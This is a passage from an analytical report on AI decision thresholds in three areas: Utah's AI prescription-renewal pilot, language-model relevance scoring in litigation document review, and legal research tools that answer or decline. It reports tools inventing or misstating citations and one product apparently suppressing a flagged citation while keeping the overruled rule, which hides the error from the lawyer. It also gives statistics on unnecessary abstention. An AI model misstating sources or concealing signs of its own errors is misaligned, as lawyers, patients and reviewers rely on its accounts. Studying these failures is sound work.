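Testing before the launch was no stronger. In its application, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by its founders, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study tested choosing treatments for new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing treatment is still safe. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the limited evidence and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results.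 The state has since taken steps to address both criticisms.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers had learned of the pilot only after it was live, and they argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

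The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that a licensed physician approved every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also invited the board, which is only advisory, to examine the rates of agreement and escalation.

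The reply addressed the immediate risk of unsupervised renewals, but not the board's objection to the later phases, when physicians would review renewals only afterwards or not at all. Even in phase one, the physician reads the AI's interview and may never speak to the patient.

The state made a stronger case in its May memorandum, arguing that ordinary renewals also often involve little reassessment. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue, and most states let pharmacists provide emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Failure to take prescribed medicines also does harm, and the state cites an estimate of 125,000 resulting deaths a year in the United States. Without Doctronic, some patients may get a hurried approval or no medicine.

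However, according to the memorandum, missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The Office considered making access to health records compulsory, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and that it document the reasons of those who declined. One reason was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the Office proposed requiring current laboratory results for blood thinners and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also described kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

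In response to the dispute, the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and formed a working group with the medical board. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the pilot's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and had no doctors.

The memorandum also asked Doctronic to delete a disclaimer of malpractice liability from its terms of service, and to lift a cap on damages for renewal decisions, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Such terms can affect where a company sets its threshold, because they make the company's loss from a wrong renewal much smaller than the patient's.

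### Tuning the system to approve more

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to overly cautious escalations. This means moving the threshold if escalation depends on a score, or loosening or removing some of the rules if it depends on rules.

At best, tuning would turn only the 87 needless escalations in every 1,000 requests into approvals. The AI would then approve 807 requests, and the first physician would question 65 of them, or 8%. But physicians identified those 87 after reviewing them, and the software would have to recognise them beforehand. If it approved 87 escalated cases at random, about 60 would be cases that physicians agreed should be escalated. Physicians would then have reason to question 125 of the 807 approvals, or about 15%. The actual rate would probably fall between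 8% and 15%, depending on how well the software can distinguish needless escalations from necessary ones, which the published percentages don't show.

Whether the extra approvals would be worthwhile depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the burden of a review, and only the burden is easy to observe. Physicians see every needless escalation, but in phase three they would see a bad approval only if it fell into the monthly sample or someone reported a problem. The state seems aware of this risk. In the data sheet, the Office welcomed overcaution in a new system and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

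Tuning would also make the existing results outdated, since the 91% applies to the system before the change. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of reviewed patients when it changes the software. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor may substantially change a tool already in use with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

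### The independent review

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, when Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, and Nonalgorithmic's 19 November article doesn't mention a change of phase.

The state has begun an independent review in which 10 volunteer clinicians are checking Doctronic's data. Nonalgorithmic also cites figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October. They show that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and the AI completed fewer than 600 (under 26%).

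That is far below the 72% in the data sheet, probably because the two figures have different denominators. The 72% may cover only requests that the AI fully assessed, while the 2,317 may include patients who failed the identity check, asked for an ineligible drug or gave up. If so, the pilot automates much less than 72% of all requests.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. If all 13 were among them, they would make up more than 2% of that group, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months.

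If the volunteers read only the conversations that Doctronic's physicians read, they can correct for any leniency among the company's reviewers, but not for facts that the patient left out. For a stronger test, the state could give the volunteers patients' full health records without the AI's recommendation and then follow the patients for several months. Most of the sample should come from renewals that the AI and the first physician both approved, because those never received a second review under Doctronic's procedure.

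## Relevance scores in litigation document review

Lawyers in large lawsuits routinely check samples of the decisions that software makes without them. In American civil cases, each side must search its own files and hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests ("responsive" documents), unless legal privilege protects them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites one case with 80 million pages and another in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

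For more than a decade, litigants have used technology-assisted review (TAR) to cut the cost of document review. Lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and a machine-learning model uses those labels to rank the rest. Unlike traditional TAR, some newer tools use a language model that follows written instructions.

Recall is the share of responsive documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of documents marked as responsive that are responsive. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are responsive, and a review marks 1,200 as responsive, 900 of them correctly. Recall is 90%, precision is 75%, and elusion is 100/8,800, or 1.1%.

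### What aiR for Review reports

Relativity, a legal software company, sells a language model tool called aiR for Review. Lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant, and the tool judges each document separately. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* lists these scores:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant | Direct, strong evidence of a link to the case or issue |
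| 3 | Relevant | Predicted relevant |
| 2 | Borderline | Some content that might relate to the case or issue |
| 1 | Not relevant | No evidence of a link |
| 0 | Highly not relevant | Also covers empty or meaningless files |
| −1 | Error | The tool could not analyse the document properly |

The tool gives a rationale with each score and, for borderline and relevant documents, quotations from the text. It also gives a "consideration", a counterargument to the prediction that names assumptions behind it or facts that could reverse it. The software searches the document for each quotation and changes the score to −1 if any is missing. If a second attempt also fails, Relativity recommends that a person read the document.

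### Relevance, uncertainty or both?

Relativity defines the score as a measure of how relevant a document is, not of how likely the model is to be wrong. By that definition, a borderline document has a weak connection to the case, and the model's uncertainty about that could be low. But *Optimizing Document Review Using Generative AI and Technology-Assisted Review*, by Sinner, Gabin and Yu (2025) of HaystackID, a company that runs such reviews, describes borderline documents as those on which the tool "cannot confidently" decide.

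The difference matters because a party must either produce a document or not. An email that mentions the disputed contract in one line may be weakly relevant but certainly responsive. A long memo about "Project Heron" may be central to the case or unrelated to it, depending on what the name refers to. Both documents could score 2. The consideration might help a lawyer tell them apart, since the one for the memo should include the prediction's dependence on the meaning of the name.

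The prompt can cause some borderline scores. After HaystackID's team rewrote its prompt, 28 of 126 borderline documents got a definite score. A few of these may have changed by chance. Scores can shift between runs even with the same prompt, usually by one level, according to Relativity, and a shift from 1 to 2 can decide whether a party produces a document.

The score seems to mix relevance with uncertainty. As with other ordinal labels, lawyers can learn the chance of error at each level only by checking a sample of documents.

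### What happens to borderline documents

Litigants treat borderline documents differently. One team used aiR to sort 7,100 documents into nine sub-issues and applied a "standard relevance cutoff score of 3" (eDiscovery Today, *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI*, 2025). Sexton's *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review* describes a contract dispute in which the client chose a cut-off of 2, so borderline documents counted as responsive. The tool had scored each document separately on ten issues, so the client could have set a cut-off of 3 for clear-cut issues and 2 for subtler ones. HaystackID's team sent borderline documents to human reviewers unless a TAR model had also ranked them low.

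*How to Test, Trust, and Thrive in a New AI Era* (Pecho) reports on a conference panel where the lawyer CJ Mahoney recommended measuring in each case how much including borderline documents would raise recall and lower precision. Robert Keeling, a partner at the law firm Redgrave, said that clients often sample or ignore these documents, but that lawyers looking for key evidence always want to see them. Keeling said he can end the review if the documents with higher scores already exceed the recall that the parties negotiated.

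An invented collection of 100,000 documents shows what is at stake:

| Score | Documents | Responsive | Share responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 9,000 | 1,200 | 13% |
| 0 or 1 | 82,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

With a cut-off of 3, the party produces 9,000 documents, including 7,800 of the 10,000 responsive ones. With a cut-off of 2, it produces 18,000, including 9,000 responsive ones. It can also have lawyers read the 9,000 borderline documents and produce only the responsive ones. Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish* suggests 60 documents an hour as a reasonable starting assumption, so reading them would take 150 hours and, at an assumed $60 an hour, cost $9,000.

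| Treatment of borderline documents | Recall | Precision | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 78% | 87% | None |
| Produce them unread | 90% | 50% | None |
| Read them and produce the responsive ones | 90% | 88% | $9,000 |

Having lawyers read the borderline documents costs $7.50 per responsive document found. Having them read everything that scored 0 or 1 would cost $82 per responsive document found, so a party might reasonably stop before that. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they missed a third of the responsive documents they read, recall would be 86%.

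In this example, treating a 3 as relevant is wrong 20% of the time, while treating a borderline 2 as not relevant is wrong only 13% of the time. A party that wanted to correct as many labels as possible would therefore read the 3s first, but one that wanted higher recall would read the 2s, because it is already producing the 3s.

### Two studies of accuracy

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared aiR's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. A pre-publication version reports 89% recall and 85% precision, but the abstract of the published article gives 83.9% and 84.7%. Accuracy varied with the type of document, and the tool performed less consistently when assigning documents to issues. Some of aiR's apparent errors may have been the human reviewers' mistakes. The researchers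 chose the sample with the client and an e-discovery vendor, and the article's introduction names no funder.

Keeling also led a study at Redgrave that compared aiR with a conventional workflow on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal requirements. In the conventional workflow, 24 people reviewed documents with Relativity's older machine-learning tool, Active Learning. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and found 73 to be responsive. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives the main results:

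| Measure | aiR for Review | Conventional workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

These figures imply that aiR marked about 10,000 documents as responsive, about 7,000 of them wrongly. If lawyers had to read all 10,000 before production, that would add about 170 hours at Everlaw's rate, but the total would still be far below 1,123 hours.

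The gap in recall is large, but it comes from one collection and one review team. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron also questions the expert decisions used to measure recall. The expert reviewed again 151 documents that aiR had marked as responsive and the expert had not, this time with aiR's rationale and citations. The expert changed 10 to responsive and 6 to borderline, which suggests that the original review had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents. Nobody checked whether reading aiR's rationale could also have led the expert to reverse correct decisions.

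Cameron sees automation bias in the changed decisions. The expert did not always defer to aiR, leaving the other 135 decisions unchanged, but without a second expert we cannot tell whether the changes corrected mistakes or the expert was merely persuaded. The exercise does show that aiR's explanations can change a lawyer's decisions.

Relativity distributes the study and calls it independent, but its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test* doesn't say who paid for the study. Cimplifi, a legal services company, hosted the data and carried out the conventional review under Redgrave's supervision, according to its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review*. Neither study's headline figures show how often documents at each score were responsive, which is what a litigant choosing a cut-off most needs to know.

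### Testing the discarded documents

Lawyers test a cut-off by reading a random sample of the documents below it. HaystackID's team sampled 2,393 documents from a set of 696,693 that no person had read, and found four relevant ones. This gave an elusion rate of 0.17%, which implies that the full set contained about 1,165 missed documents. The review had found about 25,178 relevant documents, so its estimated recall was 25,178/(25,178 + 1,165), or about 96%.

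Because the estimate is based on four documents, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 300 to 3,000 missed documents. This puts recall between 89% and 99%, even if the count of documents found is exact.

Recall can also be poor despite a low elusion rate when responsive documents are rare. If 3% of HaystackID's discard pile had been relevant, the review would have missed about 20,900 documents and recall would have been 55%. In the Redgrave study, the conventional workflow had an elusion rate of 3% even though it missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

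That workflow's own check was even more misleading. According to Cameron, the review team used the standard method of sampling the documents it had set aside and estimated its recall at 100%. When a reviewer wrongly marked a responsive document as non-responsive, the software learned from that label to discard similar documents, and the check couldn't detect the mistake. Only a random sample of the whole collection revealed the true recall of 64%.

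Reviewers can also introduce bias. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that they may judge differently when they know that every document in the sample has already been deemed non-responsive. Mixing in documents deemed responsive, without saying which are which, would reduce this problem.

An agreed protocol in an antitrust case against Zelis, a healthcare payments company, and several health insurers avoids the gap in the Redgrave team's check by validating more than the documents that no one read. The *Joint Progress Report* (2026), filed by the parties' lawyers, divides the collection into documents identified as relevant, documents that human reviewers rejected, and documents that the software excluded unread. The protocol covers older technology-assisted review (TAR) tools, not language models.

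### From TAR to generative AI in court

Courts accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) well before language models could review documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving it, on condition that lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Rio Tinto* left open how much the other side may see, which courts had disagreed about.

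Rulings on generative AI are much more recent. In December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, but found it generally acceptable as an aid to human reviewers, subject to rigorous checks. In the United States, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that no authority had yet declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive.

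The first federal decision to accept this use came on 30 June 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, and aiR was to make the final decision on whether each was responsive. People would check samples from each score category. The plaintiffs did not object to aiR making these decisions, so the court did not have to rule on whether it should. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, suggests that this may reflect growing acceptance of the technology.

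The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). An earlier order required the parties to disclose only that they were using technology-assisted review (TAR), and Beeler held that aiR was a form of TAR. To get more, the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's document production.

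Two days later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, another judge in the same district allowed more scrutiny of a review that used older TAR software. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the Commission wanted Uber's recall target raised from 75% to 85%. Judge Thomas Hixson refused because the production deadline was 11 days away, but he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 training documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive. The Commission could then check whether Uber was training the software on too narrow a definition of responsiveness.

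The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case about training data for language models, agreed to much broader disclosure in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a party using AI must disclose all its prompts and sample the discarded documents at a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of 2 points. This takes a sample of about 2,400 documents when the discarded set is large. The parties expect elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to be no more than 3%.

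In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger adds that a party must disclose its score thresholds, the initial distribution of scores, and how many documents the tool classed as uncertain. The party must also report both recall and elusion, which partly compensates for the weak 3% ceiling. Twigger, who advises litigants on discovery, found these terms surprisingly generous because no federal rule requires them and a party could argue that its prompts are protected legal work.

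### The incentive to choose a convenient cut-off

Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the producing party usually chooses both the method and the cut-off. In Chow's comparison, one decision-maker weighs the harm from an error against the burden of a review. In discovery, the producing party normally pays for the review, but its opponent bears much of the harm from a missed document. The producing party may benefit from the omission if the document would have hurt its case.

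In the invented collection, a party with a recall target of 75%, the figure Uber was using, can stop at a cut-off of 3 and leave out the borderline documents, 1,200 of which are responsive. With the 85% target that the Commission wanted, it would have to include most of the borderline documents. A party that expects those documents to be damaging therefore has a reason to negotiate for the lower target.

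A very low cut-off can also suit the producing party. Producing the borderline documents unread would hide the 9,000 responsive documents among 9,000 others, and the opponent would have to pay to sort them. For one kind of TAR, the Zelis protocol requires at least 70% recall and 60% precision, which guards against both tactics.

A party can get a similar effect without changing the cut-off. A narrower prompt lowers some documents' scores from 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1, much as Penda's staff changed what counted as a red alert by rewriting their prompt. Search terms can also remove documents before the tool scores them. If the search terms keep 80% of the responsive documents and the tool finds 90% of those, true recall is 72%, although testing the tool alone would give 90%. The Cerebras protocol requires parties to disclose when they combine search terms with the tool, and lets the opponent sample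 the documents the search terms removed.

The timing of the choice also matters, because a party could disclose good figures and then raise its cut-off. Sexton's client gave the other side its estimates of recall and precision before running the full review, and chose the cut-off of 2 afterwards. Those estimates describe the final production only if the team counted borderline documents as responsive when calculating them. The late choice probably favoured the opponent here, since including borderline documents can only raise recall.

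Litigants are more cautious when an error would harm them. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a review that used a sister tool to find privileged documents, which a party does not want to reveal. That tool also has a borderline category, and the firm found that the results needed significant human review. The Cerebras protocol requires a person to confirm every privilege decision, but it lets AI discard a document as non-responsive without anyone reading it.

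Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign a certification that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, and courts can punish a party that breaks a protocol they have entered as an order. But these safeguards against abuse work only if someone discovers the problem, and the producing party holds most of the evidence. After *Schulte*, an opponent without an agreed right to validation data has to find gaps in other ways, such as by comparing the production with documents from other sources.

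An opponent who could see the distribution of scores could challenge the cut-off much more easily. In the invented collection, the opponent would see 9,000 borderline documents just below a cut-off of 3, and could ask for an independent lawyer to read a random 300 of them under a confidentiality order. About 40 would be responsive, which is the kind of specific deficiency that the plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not show.

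## Legal research tools that decline to answer

Lawyers also use language models to research the law, and a wrong answer can end up in a court filing. The main commercial research products use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. If the search finds little of use, the product can decline to answer.

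### Errors per question asked and per question answered

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 test of three of these products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Researchers at Stanford and Yale put the same 202 questions to these products and to GPT-4 without a legal database. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision. The researchers registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand.

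They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused, gave irrelevant information, or made correct claims without citing sources for them. They counted the rest as accurate. In the table, a question is answered if the response was either accurate or hallucinated.

| Tool | Incomplete | Hallucinated, per question asked | Hallucinated, per question answered | Accurate, per question asked |
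|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 37 (18%) | 34 of 202 (17%) | 34 of 165 (21%) | 65% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 128 (63%) | 34 of 202 (17%) | 34 of 74 (46%) | 20% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 51 (25%) | 66 of 202 (33%) | 66 of 151 (44%) | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 17 (8%) | 87 of 202 (43%) | 87 of 185 (47%) | 49% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same error rate per question asked, but Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer than half as many questions, so its answers were more than twice as likely to be wrong. Of the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's tool was wrong about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI per question asked, but slightly less often per question answered.

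A low error rate per question asked can mean little, because a tool can lower it by answering fewer questions. Keeping a random 74 of GPT-4's 185 answers and discarding the rest would leave about 35 wrong answers, or 17% of the 202 questions asked. Ask Practical Law AI had the same error rate.

A lawyer deciding whether to check an answer needs to know the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, called the selective risk. A firm choosing a product also has to consider the questions the tool doesn't answer. Suppose its lawyers rely on the tool's answers without checking them, research the other questions by hand, and get 10% of those wrong. Out of 100 questions, they would research 18 by hand and get about 19 wrong overall with Lexis+ AI, compared with 63 researched by hand and about 23 wrong overall with Ask Practical Law AI.

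The table somewhat understates how often the tools attempted an answer, because correct answers without citations count as incomplete. The researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates don't show how often the tools err in everyday use. They told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer more often.

Answer length explains part of the difference in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. Assuming a constant error rate per word, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 31% of its answers if they had been as long as Westlaw's. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length accounts for a little under half of the gap.

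### Refusals that did not track errors

Ask Practical Law AI refused often because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Its refusals therefore depended on what those articles covered, which is a poor guide to whether an answer will be right. On 19 questions about legal issues on which federal appeals courts disagree, it gave 11 incomplete responses and got 7 of the other 8 wrong. This sample is small, but the 46% error rate across all its answers also suggests that refusing did little to prevent wrong ones.

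Westlaw's KeyCite system puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint, describes Westlaw answers that repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because of the flag. If so, the software left the error in the answer and removed the lawyer's easiest way to discover it. A safer design would withhold the statement too, or show the case with its flag.

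The wording of a refusal also matters. On the false-premise questions, the researchers graded "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. A lawyer can learn from the first that a search found nothing, which is useful if the search was thorough, but the second leaves the reason for the missing answer unclear.

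### Newer products

Legal products have changed since 2024, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the Stanford results to current products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a benchmark report from a company that evaluates AI products, tested three newer legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions in July 2025. The legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to a Business Wire press release from Alexi, one of the vendors.

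These scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford figures. Vals AI awarded up to three points per answer for accuracy, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. It also let vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were absent.

The products in the Vals test rarely declined to answer. Alexi reported a lack of sources on 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT did so on 8 each. Technical faults prevented 4 responses from Counsel Stack and 3 from Midpage. Because so few questions went unanswered, the error rates per question asked and per question answered would be almost the same.

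The scoring gave vendors little reason to make their tools more cautious. A substantively wrong answer and no answer both scored zero for accuracy, so guessing could raise a tool's accuracy score but never lower it. In a press release, Alexi advertises its 99% response rate as a strength and contrasts it with ChatGPT's higher rate of non-response. That comparison is useful to a lawyer only if they also know how good the extra answers are.

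Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did test the two market leaders in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, but on a narrower task. They asked whether each US state had particular unemployment insurance laws and compared the answers with a list compiled by Department of Labor attorneys. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the list.

Lexis+ AI returned a list of states that had the law, and the researchers scored any state missing from it as a "no". Alabama law lets the state deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but the list omitted Alabama. It also omitted Alaska, which has no such law. A lawyer reading the list couldn't tell whether a missing state had no such law or the search had failed. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment may have similarly misread a withheld score as a "no", and the format of Lexis+ AI's list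 encourages that reading.

The Department of Labor's list also omitted some laws. The researchers corrected for these omissions when scoring STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so some of Westlaw's apparent false alarms may be real laws. But the omissions can't explain why Lexis+ AI missed so many of the laws that were on the list.

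### When the right case is missing

Abstention matters most when no available source supports the lawyer's point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested abstention on 5,314 passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to choose which of several holdings (a case's legal rulings) the passage was citing, or answer that none applied. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so none applied.

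The six general language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. The model that did so least often, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the original test, where the right answer was always available. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when it should. Demir mostly tested small, cheap models with little reasoning and did not test any commercial research products, so stronger systems may do better.

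Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. Jev, the most cautious, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 passages. But it abstained on 26% of the passages where the correct holding was available, compared with less than 8% for every general model.

Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations in the passages with no right answer but abstained unnecessarily at least 660 more times in the others, or about five extra lookups for every wrong citation avoided. Leaving aside wrong choices where the right holding was available, Jev's caution is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does more harm than about five extra lookups. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that harm for legal research, so a vendor setting a threshold by Chow's rule would have to guess it.

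### What lawyers see

The warnings in these evaluations came in words and citations. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment and then answered from its own knowledge. Such a warning is useful if the lawyer notices it. In their preprint, Magesh and colleagues complained that vendors' documentation didn't make clear where lawyers should be careful.

Lawyers may treat a working link as a sign that the answer is reliable, especially since LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". A link shows only that the document exists. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case by a different judge. Citations also misled some of the dermatologists who used CORA.

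A more direct signal would mark the claims that need checking. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this approach to summaries of witness testimony, flagging omissions and unsupported claims to help people verify the summaries.

Some lawyers check the cases that these tools cite. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking an AI tool whether Missouri courts recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable, but the lawyer read the case it cited and found that the case didn't support it. The lawyer said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often made this kind of mistake. An interview can't show how many lawyers would have read the case, or how many would have read it under a deadline.

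### Sanctions for invented citations

Court sanctions show that checking sometimes fails. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. They include filings by people without lawyers and some judges' own orders. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because a reader has to open the case and understand it.

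BeSpacific reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer AI product. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as late as the same month.

A second lawyer's name on a filing doesn't guarantee that the second lawyer checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three attorneys broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge sanctioned two but not the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

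Penalties for false citations can far exceed the cost of a few lookups. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, and later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. But many wrong citations probably go unnoticed or do little damage, so the average cost could be much lower.

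None of this shows how often checking fails. That would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many contained errors before anyone checked them, and how many errors courts missed. The number of known cases could rise because lawyers are checking less, because more of them use AI, or because opponents and judges have started looking for mistakes. The tracker's totals also don't show whether the lawyer ignored a warning from the tool.

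### Testing whether abstention helps lawyers

None of these studies tested whether abstention or a confidence score changes what lawyers or judges decide. The evaluations tested the tools without users, and the sanctions cases include only failures that someone discovered. The experiments with physicians suggest that people respond to such signals, but the findings may not apply to lawyers, who can read the cited case, while physicians often have no comparable way to settle a diagnosis.

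For a direct test, researchers would have practising lawyers answer the same research questions after randomly assigning them to use a tool that always answers, the same tool with its low-confidence answers withheld, the same tool with those answers shown but marked as doubtful, or no AI. The tool's errors should occur naturally, and some questions should have no supporting authority. Graders who didn't know which group each lawyer was in would count unsupported citations and valid authorities that the lawyers missed. The researchers would also record the time spent and whether lawyers opened the cases they cited.

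To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of answers with unsupported citations, the study would need about 900 answers per group, or more if the same lawyers tend to repeat their mistakes. Ninety lawyers per group could answer ten questions each.

Researchers need to study judges separately, because judges check other people's citations. They could give judges or their clerks briefs containing a known number of unsupported citations, with an automated confidence score beside each citation in half of the briefs. They would then count how many unsupported citations the readers caught and how many sound ones the readers wrongly questioned. They should also give some unsupported citations high scores, to see whether readers stop checking citations that the software rates as safe.

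## Google's choice between an AI answer and a list of links

Google Search, like the legal research tools, must either answer a question or decline to, but it serves far more people. An AI Overview is a short AI-written answer, usually at the top of the results page, with links to web pages that are supposed to support it. AI Mode is a separate, chat-like version of Search that handles follow-up questions. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, with a version of Google's Gemini model writing the answer. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Google's chief executive said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had passed two billion monthly users.

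When Google shows no AI answer, the user gets the traditional list of links. This is a form of abstention, but it leaves the question to the user, who may know nothing about the subject.

### When an AI answer should appear

Google's policy as of March 2025, described in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), was to show an AI Overview where it added something to the ordinary results and where Google had "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The first condition can exclude even an accurate overview. For example, someone who types the name of a bank probably wants the bank's website, not a summary. So when no AI Overview appears, the user can't tell whether Google doubted its answer or saw no need for one.

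Google also tries to keep AI Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects, and may omit them for breaking news. It limits them in "data voids" too, which are searches for which the web has little good material. Google's May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* gives the example of a nonsensical search, "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer went viral. A shortage of good pages is a reasonable warning sign, but it misses popular misconceptions, which many pages support, and publishers can add more pages.

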